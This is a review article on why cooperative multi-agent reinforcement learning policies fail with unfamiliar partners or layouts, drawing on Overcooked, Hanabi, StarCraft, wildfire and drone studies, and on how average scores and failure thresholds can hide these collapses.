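# Catastrophic failure of cooperative AI policies outside their training conditions, and how average scores hide it

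## Cooperative policies, test conditions and what counts as a catastrophic failure

A cooperative policy is a learned rule that an artificial agent uses to choose its actions while working with a partner towards a shared goal. The partner may be a person, a copy of the same agent or a program from another developer. Developers train the policy with a limited set of partners in a limited set of places, and users then run it with other partners elsewhere. The skill often carries over, but in other cases the team's score falls to zero or below, and an average over many tests can hide the drop. Most of the evidence comes from simulated games and missions, because a simulator can run the same pairing thousands of times.

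The usual training method is reinforcement learning. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and acts, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. Over many episodes (complete runs from a starting state to an end), the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. *Brittle by Design?* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, 2026), a study of simulated aerial firefighting, describes the policy as a mapping from states to actions that the agent learns by trial and error. A neural network usually represents this mapping. Nobody specifies what the agent should do in each situation, so its behaviour in situations that never arose in training depends on how well the network generalises.

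### The formal setting

In the simplest cooperative game two players act at the same moment and receive the same reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, treat the expected return of such a game as a function of three things. In slightly simplified notation:

$$J(\pi, p, m) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} R(s_t, a_t, b_t)\right]$$

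Here $\pi$ is the tested policy, $p$ the partner and $m$ the layout, which fixes the starting state. At step $t$ the tested policy picks action $a_t$, the partner picks $b_t$, and both receive the reward $R$; the episode ends at step $H$. The sum inside the brackets is the return of one episode, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the randomness in the starting state, the two players' choices and the environment's response. Zhang and colleagues let layouts differ only in the starting state, not in the rules. Walls and equipment can still be in different places, because their positions are part of the state.

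A test condition is one pairing of $p$ with $m$. Training increases the average of $J$ over the training conditions but doesn't directly constrain $J$ under any others. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), whose method *ROTATE* trains policies to work with unknown teammates, note that the policy that is best with the training teammates may underperform with others if there is a distribution shift, meaning a difference between training and test situations. In the firefighting study, the policy assigns tactics to ten aircraft, which then choose their own targets. The fleet stays the same, and only the wildfire scenario, which takes the place of $m$, varies.

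### The Overcooked kitchen

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built what is now the most common test bed, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use it to study zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a new partner without practicing together first.

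Two cooks move around a small grid, where they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivered soup earns the team 20 points, so a score of 200 means ten soups. Carroll and colleagues scored episodes of 400 timesteps, but Zhang and colleagues gave their human participants only 200 timesteps per game, so raw scores from the two papers are not comparable.

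Each player sees the whole kitchen. In the version that *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes, the observation includes both cooks' positions and the contents of the pots. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives this full visibility as a reason to use the game, because the difficulty then comes only from the partner's behaviour.

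Five layouts are standard. In Cramped Room, the cooks share a small space and easily collide. Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a separate half with everything needed to make soup alone, though each half suits some jobs better than others. In Coordination Ring, the cooks must travel around a loop without blocking each other. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a dish without the other. Counter Circuit favours the less obvious plan of passing onions across the counter instead of carrying them round it.

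### Self-play, cross-play and held-out tests

Self-play pairs a policy with a copy of itself or with the partner it trained beside, and shows little beyond whether training worked. Cross-play pairs policies from separate training runs, often runs of one algorithm with different random seeds. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents independently on each standard layout and played every pairing for 500 episodes. On Cramped Room, the mean score was 259 in self-play and 257 in cross-play. On Counter Circuit, it fell from 163 to 59, though only the pairings had changed. Separately trained agents may, for example, have settled on different conventions, which are ways of coordinating that work only when both sides share them.

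Held-out testing keeps certain partners or layouts out of training. Carroll and colleagues split their recordings of human play into two parts and trained an imitation model on each. They used one model as a training partner and the other as a stand-in for a person during testing. Zhang and colleagues also held out layouts, including the five standard kitchens and 100 computer-generated ones. In a second game, where two agents must meet at the same goal, they combined familiar and new partners with familiar and new goal positions, which gave four kinds of condition.

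None of these tests can establish how well a policy will perform in use. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, call high cross-play scores between runs of one algorithm necessary but not sufficient. If policies from different runs can't work together, they are unlikely to work with unfamiliar partners, but policies that do work together may rely on a shared habit that unfamiliar partners lack. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues add that a held-out population, however diverse, need not resemble the partners an agent will meet in the real world. Terms also differ between papers, which matters when comparing results. Wang and colleagues, for example, use "self-play" for a partner playing with its best response, the policy that earns the most reward with that partner.

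### When a return can be negative

In standard Overcooked, the only reward is 20 points for each soup delivered, so no episode can score below zero, and a collapse shows up as a score at or near zero. Gessler and colleagues found such collapses on Forced Coordination, where agents earned about 200 points in self-play but some cross-play pairings averaged less than one delivery per episode.

Their new version of the game, OvercookedV2, allows negative scores because it can deduct 20 points for delivering the wrong dish. It also adds several recipes and hides the current one from some players. On a layout where only one cook can see the recipe, self-play agents averaged 154 points with the partners they trained with and −55 with partners they hadn't trained with. Some of the mismatched pairs stalled, which loses no points, while others kept delivering the wrong soup, which can build up a large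 negative score. How negative a return is therefore depends partly on how active the failing team was. The collapse is not inevitable in this game. On the same layout and five others, Chirra and colleagues had AI coding agents write the policies as programs, and mean cross-play returns between independent runs ranged from 120 to 218.

The firefighting score runs from −1 to 1. It starts at 1, loses up to 1 for damage (burnt area, its cost, emissions and casualties, weighted equally) and loses another 1 if the fire escapes the region. A contained fire therefore scores at least zero and an escaped one at most zero, so the sign of a single episode's score shows whether the mission failed. The sign of a mean score is harder to interpret. In the Pyrenees scenario, the harder of the two main ones, a coordinator trained on that same scenario finished training with a mean of −0.008, against −0.120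 for random tactics. The policy had learned something, but most missions still failed, and Çetinkaya and colleagues attribute the low score to a fleet too small for the fire.

In some games every return is negative, so a negative return is not in itself a failure. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) uses one such game, a particle game called Simple Spread, in which agents must cover a set of landmarks. The game gives no positive rewards. The team loses points for each landmark's distance from the nearest agent, and agents that collide lose a point. In ordinary play, trained teams that shared one network averaged about −57 with two agents and −415 with six. A positive return can also be very poor, such as one soup on Counter Circuit.

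### Fixing the failure threshold

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, treat catastrophic failure as a yes-or-no event that the tester defines beforehand. Their simulated car failed if it hit a wall, and their simulated humanoid failed if its head dropped below a set height, which meant it had fallen. Where such an event exists, it is the best criterion available, but cooperative games often lack one. Of the four games that Gross and colleagues tested, two always run for a fixed time with no terminal failure. In the other two, the terminal condition occurred in every episode they recorded, so it could not be used to distinguish good play from bad.

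Alternatively, an episode counts as a catastrophic failure if its return falls below a threshold $\theta$ that marks an unacceptable loss. The tester can also apply this rule to the mean return of a whole test condition, but must say whether a failure rate counts episodes or conditions. The tester has to fix $\theta$ before the test, because a tester who has already seen the scores can set it just below the worst one, so that no episode or condition counts as a failure.

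Testers commonly choose the threshold for catastrophic failure in one of four ways. The first is an absolute loss, such as "fewer than three soups" or "the fire escaped". The second is the score of a random or idle policy. The third and fourth use scores from validation episodes run under familiar conditions, and set the threshold at the mean minus $k$ standard deviations or at a low quantile such as the 5th percentile.

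Definitions of catastrophic failure can classify the same score differently, as an invented example shows. In a kitchen task, a steady policy averages 200 points in validation, with a standard deviation of 20 and a 5th percentile of 160. An erratic policy averages 120, with a standard deviation of 70 and a 5th percentile of 20. Two cooks acting at random deliver nothing. When each policy is paired with a new partner, both pairs score 40.

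| Rule | Threshold, steady policy | Is 40 a failure? | Threshold, erratic policy | Is 40 a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute: below 60 points | 60 | yes | 60 | yes |
| No better than random cooks | 0 | no | 0 | no |
| Below mean minus 2 standard deviations | 160 | yes | −20 | no |
| Below 5th percentile | 160 | yes | 20 | no |

Both teams served two soups, but the two statistical rules don't count this as a failure for the erratic policy. Its mean minus two standard deviations is below the game's lowest possible score, so no episode could count as a failure. The same rules are too strict for the steady policy, because they would count 140 points as a catastrophic failure when it is only a poor result.

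A random baseline shows whether training helped in the new condition, but not whether the outcome is tolerable. In the firefighting study, random tactics contained 87.9% of fires in the easier scenario, modelled on the Palisades fire in California, and 5.5% in the Pyrenees. A policy that is "no better than random" would therefore contain most fires in the first scenario and very few in the second. An idle baseline has a similar weakness in Overcooked. An idle cook guarantees a score of zero on Forced Coordination, but on Asymmetric Advantages a capable partner can keep making soup alone.

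Gross and colleagues use both statistical rules. They use $k=2$ to describe how robust each policy is, and found that between 0% and 5.6% of episodes failed over 25,000 random starts per game. To compare testing methods across games, they use the 5th percentile instead, because the share of episodes below the mean minus two standard deviations depends on the shape of each policy's returns. The percentile sets the ordinary failure rate near 5% by construction, but ties can raise it. In one game the rate rose to 8.6% because many episodes shared the threshold score and their rule counts returns at the threshold as failures. Overcooked scores move in steps of 20, so the same problem is likely there.

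Absolute loss is the only one of the four criteria that matches the word "catastrophic" for someone deciding whether to deploy a policy, and it should come first wherever someone can say what loss is unacceptable. The statistical thresholds are better used to detect departures from normal play. Testers need to calibrate them on validation episodes from familiar conditions, because if they calibrate on the new partners, low scores will lower the thresholds too.

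### Coordination failure and individual failure

A return below the threshold does not identify who or what caused the failure. Gross and colleagues use the term "coordination failure" only when each agent acts sensibly by its own estimates but the agents' choices are incompatible. Carroll and colleagues describe an example in the kitchen. A person stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the AI faces a second pot that still needs an onion. The efficient plan is for the person to add the onion and the AI to deliver the soup. But the person is about to fetch a dish. An AI that expects an optimal partner goes to fetch a dish too, and the second pot stays unfilled. Each agent's choice to fetch a dish would have been reasonable with a different partner.

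In the same study, the imitation models of human play sometimes kept repeating an action that had no effect, until the researchers added a rule to get them unstuck. A cook stuck in this way has failed by itself, whatever its partner does.

The score can be identical in the two cases, and Gross and colleagues say that a reward threshold cannot separate them. They checked how closely low returns track visible coordination problems. Among two-agent Simple Spread teams whose members had separate networks, collisions occurred in 47.6% of failed episodes and 21.7% of the others. With a shared network, the figures were 22.1% and 15.9%. Low returns therefore suggest miscoordination, but only weakly for some teams. To identify the cause of a particular failure, a tester has to log events such as collisions and duplicated errands, or watch the episode.

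## Why an unfamiliar partner can turn a good score into a large loss

Two cooks can circle a kitchen clockwise or anticlockwise, as long as both go the same way. A policy that trains with one partner needs to learn only one such convention, and its training return doesn't show that others exist. When it is paired with a partner that uses a different convention, their plans conflict and they reach states that neither saw in training. Each then chooses bad actions, which lead the other into even less familiar states. If the game deducts points for errors, the losses accumulate until the episode ends.

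### Two conventions in the climbing game

The climbing game shows the mismatch by itself, because each player acts only once. Researchers use it to study why agents that learn together often miss the best joint action. Two players choose A, B or C at the same moment. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give these payoffs, which both players receive:

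| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Player 1 plays B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Player 1 plays C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose one pair of players has learned to play A together and earns 11, while another pair has learned to play B together and earns 7. No player in either pair can gain by changing action alone. If the pairs swap partners, each new pair combines an A with a B and scores −30, although every player is doing what earned a positive score before.

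Training could plausibly produce either convention. Some learners rate each action by its average reward so far. While the partner still chooses at random, player 1's averages are about −6.3 for A, −5.7 for B and 1.7 for C, and player 2's also favour C, so both drift to C. Player 1 then gains a point by switching to B, and player 2 gains another by doing the same. The pair stays there, with a payoff of 7, because a switch to A by one player alone would yield −30. Learners that rate an action by the best reward it has ever received choose A instead. Palmer and colleagues also describe a variant in which a pair of Bs yields 14 or 0 with equal chance, and there these learners choose B. The convention can therefore change with the learning algorithm or the noise in the rewards, even when the average payoffs stay the same.

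A tester who averages over partners may not notice the problem. Let a share $q$ of the partners play B and the rest A. The policy that plays A then averages

$$11(1-q) - 30q = 11 - 41q$$

points, which stays positive until $q$ reaches 11/41, or about 27%. If one partner in ten plays B, the average is 6.9. That is almost the same as the 7 points that the B team earns in every game among its own members, yet one partner in ten costs the A policy 30 points.

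Player 1 could avoid every loss by playing C, which scores 0 against A or B and 5 against C. If 27% to 81% of partners play B and the rest play A, C is player 1's best choice, even though it scores 0. Training only with partners who play A gives a policy no incentive to learn C.

### How one mismatch becomes a long run of errors

In a longer game, players can sometimes notice a mismatch and correct it. Palmer and colleagues built a grid version of the climbing game in which two firefighters must coordinate to put out a fire, and each makes one choice that can't be reversed. Existing algorithms mostly found good joint policies when the agents could see each other while choosing, but settled on worse ones when they couldn't.

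Seeing the partner helps only if the policy has learned how to respond. When Carroll and colleagues watched self-play agents with people in Overcooked, they saw several long clashes. In Coordination Ring, the agents' play usually depended on traffic moving in one direction for a given job, but people had no preferred direction. They kept colliding until the person gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents had learned to use only the top pot. When a person filled the bottom one, the agent stood waiting for the person to deliver a soup from the top.

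How large a loss such a clash causes depends mostly on whether the pair can recover. In an invented game of 100 steps, a pair has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the states it knows, and it loses 2 points for every step it spends outside them. If the pair always returns after one step, it loses about 2 points per episode on average. If it never returns, the chance of being outside at step $t$ is $1 - 0.99^t$, so on average it spends about 37 steps outside and loses about 74 points. If the game lasts 200 steps instead, the pair that never returns loses about 229 points, about three times as many.

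Policies trained only with each other get little practice recovering from unfamiliar states, because a well-matched pair rarely enters them. Even a small error about how the partner will act can leave a pair stuck. Carroll and colleagues tested a planning program with a simulated human trained on half of a set of recordings of human play. The program did well when it had an exact model of that simulated human, but it got stuck in loops when its model was trained on the other half of the recordings.

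One agent's errors can also spread to its teammates, so a single faulty agent can make the whole team perform badly. *Coach-Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a team of marines in the strategy game StarCraft II. When one marine took random actions to simulate a fault, a healthy marine that had trained only with working teammates also stopped acting sensibly. This is a single illustrated case.

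When unfamiliar partners fail to coordinate, the scoring rules determine whether they get a low score, as in standard Overcooked, or a large loss, as in OvercookedV2. Mismatched pairs averaged −55 on one OvercookedV2 layout.

### Human partners and Hanabi

Carroll and colleagues' study is the best-known early evidence that strong self-play scores do not carry over to play with people. Agents trained through self-play had already beaten human experts at games such as Go, but Carroll and colleagues argued that competition had hidden the problem, because an agent gains when its opponent makes a mistake. In their small competitive example, the agent expects 3 points and receives 7 because the opponent errs. When a partner errs in the cooperative example, the agent expects 8 points and receives 1.

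Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online, and each played all five standard kitchens with one type of agent. One type had trained in self-play, another with a population of similar agents, and the third with an imitation model of human play. The imitation-trained agent scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, though smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people narrowed the gap by adapting to their partners. In Cramped Room, for instance, the self-play agent always carried soup out by the same route, and people learned to stay out of its way.

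Weak human play does not explain the whole gap. In simulation, an agent trained with the same model used for testing scored far above the self-play agents, so higher scores were possible with that partner. It is harder to rule out that training with the imitation model may help simply by showing the agent more states, since that model acts more randomly than a self-play partner. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because population training and planning should also cope with more states, yet had the same trouble. In all of these results, scores were lower but returns were not negative.

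Players of the card game Hanabi can use arbitrary conventions. They see everyone's cards except their own, and give each other hints so that the team can play cards of each colour in order, for at most 25 points. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a pair that uses the hint "blue" to mean "play your first card from the left". This convention works well if both players know it, but fails if the partner takes the hint to be about colour.

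Separate training runs can arrive at different conventions. In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023), 30 self-play runs on a tiny version of Hanabi produced incompatible conventions, though the runs differed only in their random starting values. Players from runs with different conventions miscoordinated when paired. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) reports 320 runs in each of two simple lever-choosing games. In one game, the runs split about equally between two incompatible groups of policies. In the other, a clear majority fell into one group, so a tester who trains only a few partners could easily miss the minority convention.

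How much reward agents lose with an unfamiliar partner depends on how much the task requires coordination. In an early measurement, *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found that agents in a small grid game lost 34.2% of their reward when their partner came from another, otherwise identical training run. Agents had no such loss in two other games, which did not appear to require coordination.

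In full Hanabi the losses were larger and harder to remove. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) found that separately trained agents of one strong self-play method followed very different policies and often miscoordinated. It proposed Other-Play, a training method that discourages arbitrary conventions by treating equivalent features of the game, such as the colours, as interchangeable. This raised cross-play scores considerably, but some conventions remained. In the three-player results of *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Other-Play agents scored 23.98 in self-play, 17.36 with agents from other training runs and 12.18 in teams that included a bot imitating human play. The last score is about half the first, but this too is only a lower score, because Hanabi scores cannot fall below zero.

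Later work found that self-play does not always cause such a drop. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) compares two agents trained by self-play. The older agent, R2D2, had a score that fell quickly with partners trained from other seeds, while the newer one, R3D2, scored as well in cross-play as in self-play. The paper attributes the difference to how R3D2 represents the game. To guard against private conventions, Chirra and colleagues (2026) told the coding agents that wrote their Hanabi policies not to assume that partners would share their strategy, roles or communication conventions.

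### One new member in a StarCraft team

When a team has more than two agents, a tester can replace one and keep the rest. *MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) did this in small StarCraft II battles, where a separate agent controls each unit. It replaced one randomly chosen agent in a trained team with an agent from a separately trained population, and left the other agents and the rules of the battle unchanged.

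The study compared two methods that learn to predict how a battle will develop and use those predictions to plan. MetaMind, the study's own method, also infers teammates' goals from their actions. MARIE, an older method, trains on information pooled from the whole team. With intact teams, the mean win rate over 13 battle maps was about 83% for MetaMind and 81% for MARIE. After a newcomer replaced a teammate, MetaMind's median win rate averaged 62.7% over eight maps and MARIE's averaged 25.9%. A third method relied on messages that its agents had learned to exchange. Its coordination collapsed because the newcomer did not share the agents' code, which made the messages meaningless.

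The intact-team scores did not show this gap, but its size should be treated with some caution. The two comparisons use different numbers of maps, and MetaMind could fine-tune its inference about teammates on a few interactions, so its result does not measure how well it plays with teammates it has just met. Wang, Shelim and colleagues also say that MetaMind has far fewer catastrophic failures. Their evidence is the 25th-percentile win rate, which is 59.4% for MetaMind and 23.0% for the other method. That percentile is close to the median for both methods and reveals little about the very worst teams. Win rates also do not show how heavily a team lost.

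### Partners who do not react or who stop working

Two policies that train together each learn to expect the other to respond. A partner that follows a fixed plan breaks this expectation, even if the plan is sensible. *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (Szot, Jain and colleagues, 2023) tested simulated household robots with eleven unseen partners. Eight were learned policies. The other three followed fixed scripts and did not try to avoid collisions, which end an episode in failure.

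In a table-setting task, a robot that had trained with eight self-play policies succeeded in 57.7% of episodes with those partners and 18.0% with unseen ones. Both tests used unfamiliar house layouts, so the layout alone cannot explain the fall. With the unseen partners, the pair was also about 30% less efficient than one robot working alone, so the second robot was a hindrance. The 18.0% covers all eleven unseen partners, only some of which were scripted, so the others may also have contributed to the fall. Success does not always fall with unseen partners. In a house-tidying task, the same training method succeeded in 34.2% of episodes with familiar partners and 52.7% with unseen ones. Szot and colleagues attribute a similar rise for another method to some of the unseen partners being better at the task.

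A partner that stops acting can make the team's return negative. Zhao and colleagues trained two agents to press two buttons on a grid within 20 steps. Each step scores −1, or 5 if an agent presses a button. The agents learned to press one button each. When one of them stayed still from the start, the other pressed its own button and then wandered until time ran out. Under those rules the team scores −14, from one step at 5 and nineteen at −1. The moving agent could observe only its own position, so it could not see that its partner had stopped.

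In StarCraft, part of the damage comes from having fewer working units, however well the others play. To reduce this effect, Zhao and colleagues built a map on which eight marines were strong enough to spare some. When they raised each marine's chance of a fault from 1% to 10%, the standard policy's win rate fell from 94.1% to 71.6%, while that of a policy trained with faults fell from 94.2% to 81.1%. Better play could therefore have avoided between nine and ten points of the standard policy's fall. On an evenly matched map, the standard policy fell from 85.3% to 43.6% and the fault-trained one from 88.0% to 51.7%, which suggests that most of that fall came from the lost strength.

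A drone experiment shows how much a policy's performance depends on the team sizes used in training. Lamenza, de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, simulated drones that collect data by flying close to sensors on the ground. A mission succeeds if the team reaches every sensor within 500 seconds. One policy always trained with five drones and another with teams of one to eight, and no drones failed during training. Both policies then started missions with five drones, while each drone's chance of failing permanently at each step ranged from 0 to 1. The simulator always kept at least one drone flying.

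As drone failures became more likely, the success rate of the five-drone policy dropped sharply, while the policy trained on varied teams maintained a high success rate. In a separate test with mild failure rates and varied starting teams, a policy trained this way succeeded in more than 99% of missions, with or without drone failures. Unlike the agent in the button game, the surviving drones could see that a teammate had gone, because it vanished from their observations. The five-drone policy still failed, presumably because it had never learned to act in a smaller team. Lamenza and colleagues trained each policy only once, so the gap between them might differ in another run. A failed mission could have missed one sensor or most of them, so the success rate does not show how large the losses were.

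### Free-riding learned in training

A policy may also score well because its training partner does most of the work. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* that such free-riding is a major reason why cooperation fails with new partners. They explain it with a game in which two players each receive 1 point if at least one works, and any player who works loses 0.4 points.

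| | Payoffs | Team total |
|---|---|---|
| One works, one idles | 0.6 and 1 | 1.6 |
| Both work | 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Both idle | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The pair in which only one member works has the highest total, so the team's score doesn't show that the other contributes nothing. If the idle member is paired with another idle one, the total falls to zero.

To see whether training produces this pattern, Qu and colleagues built a small kitchen grid. The team earns 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in the pot, while agents lose 0.2 points for each move and 2 for a collision. They did 30 training runs with a standard method in which each agent learns separately. In every run, one agent learned to avoid moving and rely on the other's work. Pairing agents from different runs then produced a checkerboard of good and bad scores. If agents in each position become idlers equally often,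 a quarter of the new pairs contain two idlers and another quarter contain two workers.

Two agents that never move score zero, which is a collapse but not a negative return. Active agents can do worse, since a cook that moves on all 128 steps of an episode without achieving anything loses 25.6 points, before any collisions. When Qu and colleagues trained policies to guard against a less helpful partner, both agents shared the work, and in this kitchen, unlike in the small game, sharing also scored higher.

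Private costs make free-riding attractive, but agents can learn to free-ride without them. Qu and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a game of tag in which two chasers share every reward. Carroll and colleagues had noticed that, from one starting position in Asymmetric Advantages, their imitation-trained agent left most of the hard work to the simulated human. Training with more partners does not necessarily prevent free-riding. Qu and colleagues trained one policy with 30 frozen partners, three snapshots from each of ten self-play runs, and it still learned to free-ride. They attribute this to the pool of partners, because the self-play runs had produced much the same behaviour.

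### Policies that never learned to read their partner

Any of these mismatches would do less harm if the policy could work out what kind of partner it had and adjust. In ten rounds of the climbing game, an A-player and a B-player lose 300 points if neither changes. If only the A-player switches, after the first round, they lose 30 and then earn 7 in each of the remaining nine rounds, for a total of 33. But if both switch after every loss, they still choose different actions each round and lose 300. Adapting well therefore requires some idea of whether the partner will adapt too.

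Whether a policy learns to infer anything about its partner depends on its training. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained Overcooked agents with memory but no dedicated component for modelling others. The partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the agent could decide which of the two jobs its partner did. To find out what the agent had learned, the researchers tested whether a simple classifier could predict the partner's speeds from the agent's memory.

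The classifier did best on agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign the jobs. When Mon-Williams and colleagues removed that ability, the classifier's accuracy fell below its accuracy on agents trained with a single partner. Varied partners alone were therefore not enough, and the agents learned most about their partners when they could act on the information. Agents that had also experienced partner changes in training could adjust during an episode. When a partner with the opposite strengths took over halfway through, soup production dropped and then recovered on all three layouts tested.

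Agents without this skill did worse in a harder version of the task, where they could see only their own square and what they were carrying, and their new partners ranged from competent to erratic. Agents with memory that had trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode. The same kind of network trained with one partner delivered 5.8, and an agent without memory delivered 1.08. The two networks with memory make the better comparison because they differ only in their training partners. An agent that sees one square and remembers nothing would struggle to follow the cooking at all, so its poor result may have little to do with its partner. Its score was very low, but it was not a negative return.

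Mon-Williams and colleagues' agents learned to handle unseen partners without any human data. This suggests that exposure to varied behaviour accounts for at least part of the benefit that Carroll and colleagues found in 2019, a point the earlier study left in doubt. But Mon-Williams and colleagues tested only simulated partners, which differed in speed or reliability. A partner with an incompatible convention may be harder to recognise, and in a game like the climbing game the first mistake can already lose more than several good rounds earn.

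## Why an unfamiliar layout can cause collapse, alone or together with a new partner

A policy can also collapse when the layout changes but its partner stays the same. If the onions never move during training, a cook that has learned "walk three squares left and interact" earns the same reward as one that has learned "find the onions and pick one up", so training doesn't favour the more general rule. When the onions are moved, the first cook still walks three squares left, where there are no longer any onions.

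### Actions tied to positions and routes

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case. The researchers trained Overcooked agents in one standard kitchen at a time, using two methods designed to prepare them for new partners. In fictitious co-play, a policy trains with a pool of self-play partners saved at different stages of their learning. In E3T, the training partner acts partly at random and the policy learns to predict its actions. When the researchers generated 100 new kitchens with the same rules and equipment, agents from both methods scored zero in every one.

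Jha and colleagues argue that the agents scored zero because they had memorised moves to particular cells instead of learning the general task of cooking onions and delivering them. This is plausible, but a score of zero doesn't show how much the agents had failed to learn, because a pair that can do everything except find the plates also scores zero. People paired with self-play and fictitious co-play agents also did badly in a kitchen the agents had never seen, and they rated these agents the most frustrating.

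Some policies fail in new layouts even though they could not have memorised any positions. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to drive to a goal alone. They gave it a laser scanner and the direction and distance of the goal, and regularly changed the map during training. Policies trained on open maps with scattered obstacles reached the goal on 99.5% of new maps of that kind, but on only 3.3% of mazes. In the other mazes, they hit something. They had presumably learned a way of driving that works where there is plenty of room.

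Policies trained in mazes succeeded 41.9% of the time on maps assembled from tiles, which mix open areas with corridors. Most of their failures were timeouts, not collisions. On one example map, a maze-trained robot kept circling the goal, which Jestel and colleagues attribute to a speed suited to corridors.

In a team, moving an object can change which job each cook should do, as well as which route to take. Suppose in Asymmetric Advantages the left cook stands near the serving area and far from the onions, so it delivers the soup while its partner fills the pots. If the onions and the serving area swap places, the cooks should swap jobs. A policy that learns only the new routes would keep doing the job that is now slower for it. If its partner has switched jobs, both cooks will deliver and nobody will fill the pots.

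Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, built two such changes into a test based on OvercookedV2. One turns a small kitchen upside down, putting the pot at the bottom and the serving area at the top. The other leaves the walls and walking routes almost unchanged but removes a sign. In the training kitchen, signs on both sides show the current recipe. In the test kitchen, only the right side has one, so the left cook has to work out the recipe from the ingredients its partner picks up.

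### A wildfire coordinator in a harder scenario

The firefighting study by Çetinkaya and colleagues measures how a trained policy performs in a new scenario with the same team. The fleet has five seaplanes, which carry more water, and five electric aircraft, which can take off vertically and refill from small ponds. Every ten minutes, a central coordinator gives each aircraft one of 17 tactics, which specify what to protect, how to follow the fire and how to drop the water. An episode ends when the fleet contains the fire, when the fire leaves the 10-by-10-kilometre area or after 24 hours.

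Only the coordinator learns in this team, because the aircraft pick their targets by fixed preferences. Since one policy directs the ten aircraft, the study can't show whether independently trained agents would clash. But no partner with a different convention could have caused the losses, which makes the results easier to interpret here.

Çetinkaya and colleagues trained one coordinator on 150,000 simulated fires in the easier Palisades scenario and another on the same number in the Pyrenees. They tested both on 1,000 fires per scenario, with identical ignition points and weather for every policy. For comparison, they tested random tactics and a fixed rule that sent the seaplanes to protect towns and the electric aircraft to protect water sources.

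| Source of tactics | Fires contained, Palisades | Fires contained, Pyrenees | Mean score, Palisades | Mean score, Pyrenees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tactics | 87.9% | 5.5% | 0.860 | −0.122 |
| Fixed rule | 87.4% | 7.5% | 0.853 | −0.088 |
| Palisades-trained coordinator | 98.1% | 6.2% | 0.972 | −0.113 |
| Pyrenees-trained coordinator | 95.5% | 15.5% | 0.943 | 0.017 |

In the Pyrenees, the Palisades-trained coordinator did not score significantly better than random tactics (mean difference 0.008, 95% confidence interval −0.005 to 0.022), and it scored significantly worse than the fixed rule. The fires were harder there, which explains why every score fell, but a coordinator trained in the Pyrenees contained more than twice as many of the same fires as the Palisades-trained one.

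In the reverse transfer, the Pyrenees-trained coordinator scored only 0.029 less in Palisades than the one trained there. Çetinkaya and colleagues describe this difference in one passage as not statistically significant, but it is significant in their own paired test (p = 0.0012). The difference looks larger as a count of failures, since 45 fires in 1,000 escaped under the Pyrenees-trained coordinator and 19 under the local one. Under random tactics, 121 escaped.

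Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that the easy Palisades scenario put too little pressure on the coordinator trained there to learn good tactics. Random tactics already contain about seven in eight Palisades fires, so few training episodes reward a better choice. Results from a third scenario, on the Greek island of Salamis, fit this explanation. It was harder than Palisades and easier than the Pyrenees, and neither coordinator had trained there. The Pyrenees-trained coordinator averaged 0.785, against 0.588 for the fixed rule and 0.420 for random tactics. The Palisades-trained coordinator averaged 0.381, below random tactics.

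The hardest training scenario isn't necessarily the safest choice. The scenarios differ in vegetation, weather and warning time as well as difficulty, and each coordinator comes from a single training run. In the robot study, policies trained on mazes, the hardest maps, averaged 66.8% success over the four kinds of map, while policies trained on the more varied tile-based maps averaged 86.1%. Variety within the training layouts may therefore matter as much as difficulty. Even within the Pyrenees scenario, a coordinator trained on fires from a single ignition point did much worse when the ignition point varied.

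A policy's score can fall sharply without the policy losing its advantage. In hotter, drier and windier weather than it had trained on, the Palisades-trained coordinator's mean score in its own scenario fell from 0.972 to 0.346. Random tactics fell further, from 0.860 to 0.116, so the coordinator's lead doubled. The fleet could no longer contain as many fires, but the coordinator's tactics were still useful, whereas in the Pyrenees its lead over random tactics disappeared.

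### Training in many kitchens

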